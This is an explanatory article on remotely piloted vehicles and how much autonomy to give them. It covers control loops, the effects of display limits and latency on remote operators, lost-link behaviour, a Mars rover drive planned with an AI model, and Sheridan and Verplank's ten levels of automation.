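# Remotely piloted vehicles: how much autonomy to give them, from a limited display to full autonomy

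## What lies between remote control and full autonomy?

A remotely piloted vehicle has no operator on board. A person controls or supervises it over a data link, which may be a radio channel, a satellite relay, a mobile network or a cable. The vehicle may operate in the air, on land, on or under water, or on another planet. Designs differ mainly in how much the person does, from steering by hand with only a video picture and a few readings to reading the result after the vehicle has carried out the whole mission itself.

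Several names for these vehicles overlap. *Drone* is the everyday word for an aircraft without a pilot on board, whether or not anyone is flying it from the ground. A *remotely piloted aircraft* is a drone flown by a pilot at a distance, so the term excludes aircraft that fly with no pilot at all. An underwater *remotely operated vehicle*, or ROV, is a submersible usually tethered to a ship. An *uncrewed ground vehicle* is a land vehicle with nobody on board, such as a bomb-disposal robot or a car with nobody in it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance page *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* defines an *unmanned aircraft system* as the drone together with its control unit and any other equipment it needs to operate, such as a launching catapult.

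Some of the earliest remotely piloted aircraft in regular service were targets. In the 1930s British forces flew a radio-controlled biplane, the Queen Bee, for anti-aircraft gunners to shoot at, with a person on the ground commanding each manoeuvre. Controlling every movement this way works badly when signals are delayed. In 1965 William Ferrell published experiments in which people operating a remote arm over a delayed link made a movement, waited to see its effect and then corrected it, so the job took longer in proportion to the delay. Two years later Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, proposed supervisory control, in which a person gives the machine a goal and a computer at the far end works through the steps without waiting for further signals. Much of the early interest came from undersea work, where divers were nearing the limits of safe depth. The Office of Naval Research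 was sponsoring Sheridan's research on supervisory control, according to a report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was building an arm for a free-swimming submersible. At MIT a student was developing an arm whose operator could store a string of commands, such as taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, and replay them at the press of a button. This programme led to the review by Sheridan and Verplank (1978) in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which included the first scale of automation.

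### Three nested loops

A control loop is a cycle in which a person or computer measures the vehicle's state, compares it with the desired state and acts on the difference. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the control of an uncrewed aircraft into three such loops, one inside another. The innermost loop stabilises and steers the aircraft. The middle loop handles navigation, which means reaching the points on the route on time and avoiding forbidden or dangerous areas. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which is the camera or other equipment carried for the mission. In this loop somebody examines the sensor data and decides how to respond. Checking the health of the vehicle's systems is a separate task alongside all three loops, and a busy operator gets to it last.

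The loops run at different speeds. According to *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), steering and braking on the road take place over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and the choice of route over minutes to hours. The match with aircraft is not exact. Navigation is the outermost loop for a car because a car's mission is mostly to reach its destination, whereas an inspection drone still has to carry out the inspection after it arrives.

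Each outer loop depends on the loops inside it, since an aircraft must stay in the air to inspect anything. Cummings and colleagues therefore conclude that an operator who flies by hand uses most of their mental capacity on the innermost loop, leaving only the remainder for navigation and the mission. They link numerous crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, to operators who were overloaded or attended to the loops in the wrong order.

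For this reason, autonomy usually replaces the person from the innermost loop outwards. Stabilising and steering is fast, repetitive work under known physical laws, which suits a computer, and handing it over frees much of the person's attention. The outermost loop needs judgement and experience, which Cummings and colleagues thought in 2007 that automation in general could not supply. That opinion is now dated, as software can pick out a suspect patch in an image without help. The order also has exceptions, such as when a pilot flies by hand while software marks defects in the video.

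Once a computer closes the inner loop, teleoperation (continuous manual control from a distance) becomes supervisory control. Olson and Wuennenberg explain this with Sheridan's model in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*. The operator enters goals, such as a waypoint (a position on the route), a speed or an altitude, into a computer that also displays the state of the vehicle. That computer passes the goals to a lower-level computer, which translates them into commands for the motors and control surfaces. The operator's five remaining jobs are to plan what the vehicle should do, instruct it, monitor it, intervene when it goes wrong, and learn from the result.

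### One inspection at six positions

Suppose a small four-rotor drone is inspecting twenty kilometres of pipeline with a camera, and it comes across a power line that is missing from the map and a dark patch beside the pipe that could be oil. What the operator sees, decides and does about them depends on where the design sits between manual steering and full autonomy, as does the drone's behaviour when the link fails. The settings described here are typical, but a builder can choose others.

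At the first position, the pilot has a limited display and steers by hand. The camera picture fills a screen or a pair of goggles, with the battery level in a corner. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* lists several weaknesses of such views, including a very narrow field of view, poor imagery, sensors that often point away from the direction of flight, and difficulty in working out where the aircraft is and which way it faces. The pilot decides everything, from the next metre of movement to whether a dark patch deserves a closer look, and has to spot hazards such as a thin wire in the video. Electronics on board balance the four motors, which a person could not do by hand, but they don't level the drone or hold it in place. If the link fails, the drone can do very little on its own, and a common setting cuts the motors and lets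 it drop.

Stabilised flight adds sensors and software that keep the drone level and hold its position against the wind. The display also shows the drone's height, speed and position on a map. The pilot still chooses every movement and still has to see the wire, but can let go of the sticks beside the dark patch and take time to study it. These sensors and software also give the drone better options when the link fails. Typically it hovers for a few seconds, climbs to a height that the pilot set before take-off, and flies straight back to the launch point. The pilot has to have chosen a height that clears the power line, because nobody can intervene during the return. Even so, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, does not count this as autonomous operation, because the drone is only carrying out a pre-programmed emergency procedure.

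With waypoint following, the autopilot takes over the steering as well. The operator draws a route along the pipe before the flight, then watches the drone's progress on a map next to the camera picture. Olson and Wuennenberg argue that a supervisor may need to see the automation's current mode, targets and limits more than attitude and airspeed. They also want displays to highlight every change that an instruction will cause, because in conventional aircraft an edit to the horizontal route can unexpectedly alter the vertical one. When the operator sees the dark patch, they pause the route and add a waypoint above it. The wire is harder to deal with, because a simple autopilot follows the route into anything that crosses it unless the operator presses stop. If the link is lost, the drone either finishes the route and stores its pictures on board or breaks off and returns, depending on what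 the operator chose in advance.

Under management by consent, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. Software on the drone detects the patch, plans a detour to photograph it from lower down and sends the plan to the operator, who sees the image and how much battery the detour would use, then accepts or refuses. The operator has plenty of time to decide about the patch. But if a drone flying at 10 metres per second detects a wire 60 metres ahead, the operator has six seconds, less the delay on the link, to read the proposal, judge it and answer. Olson and Wuennenberg call for "informed consent" in collision avoidance, meaning enough information and enough time to judge the proposal, and note that research suggests this is hard to provide under time pressure. A multirotor could gain time by braking to a hover before sending the proposal, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover.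 If the link fails, the drone can't receive approval, so it drops its proposal and keeps to the approved route or returns.

Management by exception reverses the default, so that the computer acts unless the operator vetoes in time. The drone diverts around the wire or descends to the patch, and the operator sees a notice and can stop it. Cummings and colleagues describe a veto given before the computer carries out its decision, while Olson and Wuennenberg describe a manoeuvre that has already started and that the operator may interrupt. The later veto is more practical when a wire is a few seconds away. The operator no longer has to approve each step, but Olson and Wuennenberg suspect that this arrangement may be more demanding, because the operator has to recognise what the vehicle is doing, and why, in order to object. If the link is lost, no veto can get through, and unless the software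 checks the link separately, it cannot distinguish a dead connection from an operator who has no objection. A cautious design sends the drone home when this happens, while a design that lets the mission continue makes the drone fully autonomous until the link returns.

At full autonomy, a person sets the job, such as inspecting this stretch every Tuesday, and later reads a report with the dark patch marked on it. Nobody watches the flight. The drone leaves its docking station, avoids the wire, photographs the patch and returns. Losing the link delays the report but does not change the flight. Olson and Wuennenberg found it unclear what information, if any, to give an operator who cannot override the machine. The designers made the human decisions behind such a flight in advance, when they settled how the drone should respond to wires and stains.

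The six positions simplify seven modes that the aviation researcher Charles Billings described, and the formal scales divide the range in other ways. A single drone can also occupy different positions for different tasks at the same time. Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of an aircraft that reports its location automatically while its operator avoids collisions by hand, because the designers do not trust the alarms. The pipeline drone might well follow waypoints by default, need consent before it descends, and avoid wires on its own.

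A proposed US rule, Part 108, may soon narrow the choice for this kind of flight. It would govern routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists infrastructure inspection among the uses it could transform. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the proposal would have "flight coordinators" issue high-level commands through automated systems. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting, meaning the first two positions. The rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

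### Effectiveness, awareness and workload

Positions can be compared by mission effectiveness, the extent to which a vehicle achieves its objectives within limits of time, loss and harm. For the pipeline, the objective might be pictures of the whole twenty kilometres that are sharp enough to show a leak, and the limits might be one working day, no crashed drones and no injuries on the ground. Smooth flying is only a means to this. A drone fails if it holds its course perfectly but photographs the wrong side of the pipe, or if it finds every leak but comes down on a road.

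Situation awareness is one of two properties of the operator's situation that affect the outcome. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next, a definition that Merat and colleagues adopt. For example, an operator may notice that the drone's ground speed has fallen, understand that it is flying into a headwind, and predict that the battery will not last for the trip home. An operator who notices only the fall in speed can lose the drone despite reading the display correctly.

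The other is workload, the share of a person's limited attention that their current tasks take up. Flying by hand makes workload high, and an autopilot lowers it. But more automation does not always mean less work. Cummings and colleagues point out that management by consent can overload an operator with requests, especially one who has several aircraft to look after. Awareness and workload also interact. A pilot who steers by hand is busy but notices every gust, through the controls or in the picture, whereas a supervisor has attention to spare and may turn it to something else.

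### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and psychologists describe an operator's involvement using "the loop", a metaphor from control theory. Merat and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about what the loop was, so they proposed definitions for driving that also apply to other vehicles. A person is *in the loop* when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the situation, *on the loop* when monitoring without physical control, and *out of the loop* when not monitoring, even if they are holding the wheel. By monitoring, Merat and colleagues mean understanding how the situation will develop as well as watching it. They treat the three states as levels of engagement along a continuum. In the pipeline example, the pilot in the first two positions is in the loop, if attentive. The operator in the next three is on the loop while they keep monitoring the drone.

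"Out of the loop" can also describe a person whom the designer deliberately removed from control. Merat and colleagues trace an early use to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, in which the air traffic controller "could be left out of the loop" while a computer directed the planes. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention is in a different position, because the design still relies on that person to step in. It is clearer to keep "out of the loop" for an operator who is nominally in charge but has lost the awareness or practice needed to intervene, and to call a system without a human role fully autonomous. The kind of fault a crash reveals depends on this distinction. Merat and colleagues argue that a collision is not a human factors problem if the design required no supervision.

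Some designs fall between the two. A car may allow its driver to stop watching the road but require the driver to respond when it requests a takeover. This design is meant to take the driver out of the loop, but Merat and colleagues warn that in practice the driver may have to keep monitoring to be ready.

Regulators define full autonomy in different ways. In its drone regulation, the European Union (2025) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot because it can cope with unforeseen emergencies, while an automatic drone flies a set route and needs a pilot for anything its programmers did not foresee. A very capable drone with a working stop button is therefore autonomous by EASA's description but not under the regulation, and the reverse is true of a crude drone built without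 a radio.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop most talk of loops. They object that "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human can do, and that "on the loop" usually means only that somebody could intervene. They are mainly concerned with software that makes decisions about people, where there is no loop because no signal returns to its starting point. They accept that a remotely controlled machine has one, since sensor data flows to the operator and instructions flow back. Their distinction between information and control is still useful for vehicles, because an operator can have an excellent picture of a flight and hardly any means of changing it. For example, Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, offered only a limited form of manual control when Olson and Wuennenberg wrote about it.

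Designers therefore have to decide how much of each loop to give to the computer, for a particular vehicle on a particular mission, to make the mission as effective as possible. The decision has to account for normal operation, periods when the link is down, and automation failures, when the operator has to take back a task that they may not have performed for some time.

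## What limits an operator who sees the vehicle only through a data link?

Without instruments, a pilot on board can feel the seat press harder in a turn, hear the engine note change under load, and notice movement at the edge of vision. A remote operator gets only what the designers chose to measure, send and display, and gets it late. The missing information and the delay matter most for manual steering, the innermost of the three control loops, and are much of the reason for wanting to move that loop on board.

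### What stays behind in the vehicle

People judge their own speed partly from how fast the scene moves past at the edges of their view. A narrow camera picture cuts off most of that motion, so a vehicle tends to seem slower on a screen than it is. The operator also loses peripheral vision's early warning of a cyclist or another aircraft coming from the side.

A driver on board can feel a skid begin, because the inner ear and skin respond to acceleration before the view visibly changes. A remote operator has to wait until the skid shows in the picture, and so would start correcting late even over a perfect link. Howard (1974), in *Display Requirements for the Final Approach and Landing Phase*, recorded that NASA pilots found a motionless simulator more exhausting than the real remotely piloted aircraft, because they had to concentrate hard on the instruments for cues that outside vision and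 motion normally supply. Passengers may suffer too, since the operator doesn't feel the jolts. Papaioannou and colleagues found that remote driving often made motion sickness worse.

Sound is easier to restore. Vay, which rents out remotely driven cars in Las Vegas, fits them with external microphones and plays the traffic noise through the remote driver's headphones (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025, *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*).

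Depth is harder to judge through a single fixed camera than in person. Two eyes receive slightly different views, and moving the head shifts near objects against far ones. The camera provides neither cue, so the operator has to rely on perspective, shadows and the known size of familiar things. These work for a parked car but poorly for a bare rock face or a wire.

One of the camera picture's three limits is its field of view, the angle it covers. A wider lens shows the kerb and the cyclist alongside, but it spreads the same pixels over more of the scene. Extra cameras avoid this, although they need more data and their pictures rarely match exactly where they join.

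Camera resolution limits what the operator can make out. Each camera on the test vehicle in *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) covered about 84 degrees with 960 pixels, or roughly 11 pixels per degree, whereas normal eyesight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart. At this resolution, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is five or six pixels across. A wire one centimetre thick at 20 metres covers less than half a pixel and may not appear at all.

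Frame rate sets how often the picture changes. The same cameras took 15 pictures a second, one every 67 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h moves 0.9 metres in that time. Speed and direction are harder to judge when the operator sees movement in jumps, and an event that happens just after one picture is not visible until the next.

All three share the link's limited capacity. At 960 by 600 pixels, 15 pictures a second and 24 bits per pixel, one camera produces about 207 megabits a second before compression. Compression greatly reduces this, but it adds delay and blurs fine detail. Sending a sharper picture over the same link may therefore make the video jerkier or more delayed.

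### Do fuller displays help?

An obvious remedy is to add the missing information to the screen. NASA tried this in the early 1970s, when its Flight Research Center was preparing to fly three-eighths-scale models of the F-15 fighter by remote control. A B-52 bomber would release each model at 45,000 feet. Early flights would end with a parachute descent and a mid-air catch, but the engineers wanted to land later flights on a runway, and Howard investigated what the pilot on the ground would need to see.

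Howard first asked pilots to comment on a series of displays, then tested four of them in a simulator based on the Piper PA-30, a light twin-engined aircraft. The plainest showed the runway and terrain with a horizon bar, an aircraft symbol, and digits for airspeed, altitude and rate of climb or descent. Another added lines for pitch, the angle of the nose. A third also had a line marking the correct glide path. The fullest added a chevron, a V-shaped symbol that combined the height of the wheels with the speed of descent. The pilot began to raise the nose when the point of the chevron touched a ground line, then kept the point on the line to touch down at about 0.6 metres a second. Pilots could not judge height precisely when they were low, and the chevron addressed this weakness.

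Four pilots flew approaches with each display, starting 9,000 feet from the runway and 500 feet up. Howard varied the order so that practice and fatigue would not favour any display, and measured five things: descent speed at touchdown, distance along the runway at touchdown, variation in descent speed, stick activity and altitude error. None differed significantly between the displays. This doesn't show that the displays were equally good, because a test with only four pilots could have missed anything but a large difference. The pilots felt most confident of success with the chevron. Howard had originally removed everything else in the last seconds, but they wanted the pitch information back. As the display gained symbols, the clutter eventually outweighed their value.

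Half a century later, Kuczma and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real car-sized vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove it around a course about 40 metres long, where they parked, made a tight turn, wove between obstacles and stopped at a line. Each person used three views. The first used only cameras. The second used only lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and draws the surroundings as a cloud of points. The third combined a front camera picture with a lidar view from above.

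The combined view was significantly better than the cameras alone only in the drivers' usability ratings, 77.9 against 64.7 out of 100. Drivers stopped closer to the line with the combined view, at an average of 27 centimetres against 45, as expected from a view that restores depth. But they hit slightly more obstacles, 1.6 per lap against 1.5, and neither difference was significant. Lidar alone produced the lowest usability rating and the slowest laps, so depth without recognisable objects is evidently a poor substitute for a picture. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of delay, because the drivers sat beside the course and used a fast video link.

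### The cost of delay

Latency builds up in stages. The camera takes a picture, a computer compresses it, the network carries it, and another computer decodes and displays it. The operator's command then travels back, and the vehicle's motors take time to act on it. The arithmetic below counts all these stages but not the operator's reaction time, which a driver on board also has.

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so a delay of 300 milliseconds adds 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres to its stopping distance. If the driver needs one second to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a driver on board stops in about 28 metres and a remote driver in about 32.

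Driving more slowly shortens the distance a vehicle travels during the delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an experiment with a remotely driven vehicle, the combined delay of the network and the steering system reached 750 milliseconds, and the researchers considered the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, it travels 4.2 metres during the delay.

Published delays are not always comparable, because some cover one direction and others the round trip. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports about 100 milliseconds for commands travelling to a model car and 300 for the return path. The round trip therefore takes about 400 milliseconds, four times the command delay alone.

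Delay also makes steering unstable. Suppose a remotely driven car drifts left. The operator sees the drift late and steers right, but the picture doesn't show the car responding until the delay has passed, so the operator turns the wheel further. By the time the picture shows the car back in the middle of the lane, the real car is already past the middle and still moving right. The operator then overcorrects to the left in the same way.

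A simple model gives the limits. Let *x* be the distance from the middle of the lane, *τ* the delay, and *k* the strength of the correction. If the operator moves the car back at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, then

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*).

When *kτ* is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it swings from side to side, but the swings die away. Above 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a smooth return needs *k* below about 1.2 per second, which means correcting an error of one metre at no more than 1.2 metres per second. Doubling the delay halves this limit on *k*. The limits for a real car are tighter, because turning the wheel changes the heading first and the position only afterwards.

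An operator can therefore keep the vehicle stable by correcting gently. Driving slowly helps, since the same turn of the wheel moves a slower car sideways less quickly. The operator can also avoid reacting to old pictures by moving and then waiting to see the result, as William Ferrell's operators did with their remote arm. This is safe but slow, and it requires a vehicle that can wait. A rover can, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, and a car in moving traffic rarely can.

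In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) measured how abruptly control breaks down. In their simulation, a program steered a car at about 30 km/h using delayed camera images. They ran it 30 times in each of six conditions. The table gives median delays.

| Picture delay | Command delay | Approximate total | Routes completed |
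|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 9 ms | 70 ms | 30 of 30 |
| 136 ms | about 9 ms | 145 ms | 28 of 30 |
| 211 ms | about 9 ms | 220 ms | 15 of 30 |
| 287 ms | about 9 ms | 295 ms | 11 of 30 |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 295 ms | 9 of 30 |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 3 of 30 |

Completion halved as the total delay rose from 145 to 220 milliseconds. Results were similar in two conditions that had nearly the same total delay but divided it differently between picture and command, so the total seems to matter more than which direction is delayed. The paper's summary places the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds, but those are the delays that Khalil and Kwon added to a system that already had about 60 milliseconds of its own.

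Unlike people, the program did not learn to anticipate the delay, so these figures are not limits for human drivers. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot with a joystick while their commands were delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. People slowed down and strayed further from the path as the delay grew, and the first significant change from one step to the next came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Their brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that Chen and colleagues associate with a higher workload. They suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because speed and brain activity did not change significantly from 400 to 500. That is weak evidence, since a further decline could easily go undetected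 with only ten people.

In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) found that 29 students driving in a simulated city coped with a delay of 150 milliseconds about as well as with 50. There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three at 150, too few to tell apart from chance. In an earlier experiment on simulated highways, Musicant, Botzer and Shoval found significant deterioration at 250 milliseconds. These results suggest that people start to have trouble somewhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds, if the delay is steady.

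On real networks, the delay varies. The 2024 review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* states that long, variable delay makes a vehicle nearly impossible to operate. An operator can learn to steer a third of a second ahead if the delay is fixed, but not if it keeps changing. Engineers can buffer pictures that arrive early and release them at regular intervals, which makes the delay steadier but longer.

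### Remote driving on city streets

Vay's remote drivers show how far practice and restrictions can compensate for the limits of a data link. Hans and colleagues followed 14 of them over 24,221.5 kilometres in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. The drivers had three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, and they drove only in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour.

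Hard braking, acceleration and steering became less frequent over roughly the first 600 km of remote driving. Average speed rose during the first 300 km and levelled off after about 400 km, at 21 to 25 km/h. Every driver already had a licence, at least three years of ordinary driving experience and training on a closed course, so remote driving appears to be a separate skill that takes hundreds of kilometres to learn. The drivers differed widely, and with 14 of them, a few unusual ones can shift the averages.

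Hans and colleagues also compared drivers trained for particular streets with drivers who had only general training. The street-trained drivers made a hard left steering movement once every 110 kilometres, compared with once every 19 for the others. Familiarity and the layout of the roads may explain much of this difference, because the street-trained drivers went back and forth over 9 kilometres of street while the others drove across a network of 1,767 kilometres.

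*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) classifies 183 occasions in city driving when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. The study doesn't measure how much driving from a distance reduces performance, because it has no comparison with people driving the same cars from inside. Two of its three authors worked for Vay.

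### Predictive displays and path commands

A predictive display shows where the vehicle probably is now. Software uses the last known position and speed to estimate how far the vehicle has moved during the delay, then draws the estimated position over the delayed picture. The version Musicant and colleagues tested assumed constant speed and drew a black extension in front of the car. At 50 km/h with a 150-millisecond delay, the extension would be 2.1 metres long.

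Predictive displays help most clearly when the delay is long. In a simulation by Brudnak, summarised by Musicant and colleagues, a 500-millisecond delay reduced driving speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. Adding a predictive display raised speed by 29% and cut deviation by 35% compared with the delay alone. These changes multiply out to about 90% of the original speed and about 60% more deviation than without delay. Dybvik and colleagues found a 20% improvement in a precision task at 700 milliseconds, but no significant reduction in workload.

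Results at short delays conflict. Prakash and colleagues reported better path-keeping at 70 to 150 milliseconds, whereas Musicant and colleagues found no significant improvement at 150. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Drivers in the experiment by Prakash and colleagues steered continuously, taking corners and changing lanes at 10 km/h. The simulated city also required decisions, such as whether to stop for a changing light or turn across traffic. A marker for the car's position does little to help a driver judge what a pedestrian will do. It may even have hindered drivers. The extension disappeared when the car stopped and came back as it pulled out to turn left, and drivers braked harder there than they did with the short delay. The pattern is not consistent, though, because they braked less hard in one of the overtaking tasks.

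A marker drawn over an old picture also leaves everything else in the picture old. A video model could instead generate the current scene. A second paper, *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026), tested five publicly available models on simulated driving, using each to predict the next eight frames, a little over half a second. None was at once accurate, stable from frame to frame and fast enough for live use. The models were not adapted to driving, so faster or specially trained ones may do better. But no model can recover an event that happened after the last picture left the vehicle. If a child steps off the kerb in that interval, the prediction can include the child only as a guess, and a realistic image could make a wrong guess look like an observation.

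Path commands instead address delay by replacing manual steering with supervisory control, in which the operator chooses the path and the vehicle follows it. Robotaxi companies use similar remote assistance. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to give such commands to simulated cars that had reached road works they could not handle alone. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed waypoints, or picked one of up to three paths that the car proposed. Each of the 23 participants used every method with one, two, three and four cars requesting help at once, and had two minutes to get them all through.

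Picking a proposed path worked best on nearly every measure. Its usability score was 82 out of 100, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing. Its workload score was 6.1 on a 20-point scale, against 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. Participants left the most requests unresolved when they drew paths, especially with four cars waiting. They were most satisfied with picking a path. The abstract reports lower satisfaction for this method, but a lower score on that scale means greater satisfaction.

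Colley and colleagues deliberately left latency out, so the experiment cannot show how well path commands withstand it. They probably withstand it well, because the proposed paths reached up to 185 metres ahead, about 13 seconds of driving at 50 km/h, and a delay of 0.3 seconds is a small part of that. The result depends more on the assumption that at least one of the proposed paths was always good. A car that cannot interpret road works may have no good path to offer, so Colley and colleagues recommend waypoints as a fallback. Picking a path is the easiest method for the operator but demands the most from the vehicle, which has to interpret the road well enough to propose paths. Path commands also don't improve the operator's view, so someone who can't see a trench in the picture may approve a path straight through it.

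### When distance rules out steering

Radio signals fade within a short distance in sea water, so most remotely operated submersibles trail a cable. It carries live video up and commands down with little delay, which lets a pilot steer by hand. But the cable drags in currents, snags on wreckage and ties the vehicle to a ship. Without a cable, the usual link is sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. A signal takes four seconds to reach a submersible three kilometres away and return, and the link carries far too little data for normal video. An untethered submersible therefore has to hold its depth, follow its route and avoid the seabed on its own. Operators may receive only brief status messages until it surfaces.

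Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, according to NASA, and light takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. When the Perseverance rover made two unusual drives in December 2025, the planets were about 362 million kilometres apart and the one-way delay was 20 minutes. A rover that checked with Earth after each small movement would wait 40 minutes for every reply. Instead, human planners study images of the terrain and send a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. An onboard system called AutoNav steers around obstacles between the waypoints.

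Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, chose the waypoints for the drives on 8 and 10 December. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave it images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, which it used to plot a continuous route. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before transmitting them. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second.

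Engineers made only minor changes to the route Claude planned for a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor, where ground-level images that Claude did not have gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides. Such errors matter on Mars, where the Spirit rover drove into sand in 2009 and never got out. The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve planning time, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in that estimate, and two drives are not enough to test it.

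The model used for these drives worked on Earth, where people could check its output for as long as they liked, so the rover itself became no more autonomous. The model saved labour by automating planning, which the delay hardly affects. AutoNav reacts to rocks that the rover's cameras have just revealed, which the delay makes impossible from Earth. Without automated steering, the rover could drive only a few metres at a time.

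### When the link breaks

A vehicle's software cannot at first distinguish a broken link from a delayed one, so it usually waits a set time for data before treating the link as broken. If that wait is one second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres with nobody steering before the software reacts. Cutting the wait to a tenth of a second shortens that distance, but the car may then brake at every brief dropout and risk a collision from behind.

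How a vehicle should respond to a lost link depends on whether it can stop safely. Remotely driven cars rely on a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action that brings the car to a lower-risk state, typically a controlled stop. Vay's drivers practise for it in training. A stopped car may still block a junction or a tunnel, so preventing link loss also matters. Hans and colleagues made reliable coverage part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive, and often excluded tunnels for that reason.

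An aircraft that loses its link has to keep flying. A small drone typically flies home, as in the pipeline example. A larger one may fly to a chosen holding point, circle there in case the link recovers, and then continue to a landing site that its crew selected before departure. In the United States it can also transmit the code 7400, which signals a lost link to air traffic controllers. Controllers need it to behave predictably so that they can move other aircraft out of its way. An untethered submersible in trouble may drop a weight and float to the surface if there is no ice or ship above it.

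These pre-programmed responses work best when the link rarely breaks and abandoning the mission is acceptable. If the link breaks often, a vehicle that turns back each time will seldom finish a mission. Returning home may also depend on satellite navigation, which interference can block as well.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides routinely jam the radio links of small drones. Developers have responded with onboard guidance that can complete the last part of a flight without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, had reported that 60–80% of Ukrainian drones steered by live video failed to reach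 their targets, so 20–40% reached them, about twice Bondar's starting figure.

The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, and pilot error and technical faults cause some of the failures, as does jamming. Neither estimate comes from a controlled comparison in which the same crews flew with and without guidance against the same interference. Much of the information about such systems also comes from the units that use them and the companies that sell them, and both have reasons to publicise good results. Onboard guidance very probably helps when the link fails, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. It also has a drawback that success rates don't measure, since the operator can't correct a mistaken choice of target or call the drone back after the link is lost.

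## How is the amount of autonomy described and measured?

Engineers and regulators usually describe autonomy with numbered levels. A single number is convenient in a regulation or a purchase contract, but its meaning depends on what the scale measures. Some scales consider only who makes the decisions, while others also consider who is on board.

### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Sheridan and Verplank's undersea review describes ten levels of autonomy for a single decision, from a person making it alone to a computer making it without telling anyone. The table describes each level in plain words and applies it to the pipeline drone when it reaches a dark patch that could be oil.

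| Level | Who does what | The drone at the dark patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything and at most leaves the computer to carry it out | The operator notices the patch and adds a waypoint |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Software lists possible detours |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | Software lists detours and highlights the shortest |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Software shows one detour, and the operator flies it or ignores it |
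| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | The drone takes the detour once the operator accepts |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The drone announces the detour and leaves in ten seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The drone takes the detour and sends a notice |
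| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports it only if asked | The operator has to look up the detour in the flight log |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report it | The drone sends a notice only if its software rates the patch as serious |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The drone may skip the patch, and nobody may hear of it |

Level 5 is management by consent. Level 6 is management by exception, as long as the operator can veto a detour before the drone begins it. If the operator can only interrupt a detour already under way, the drone is somewhere between levels 6 and 7.

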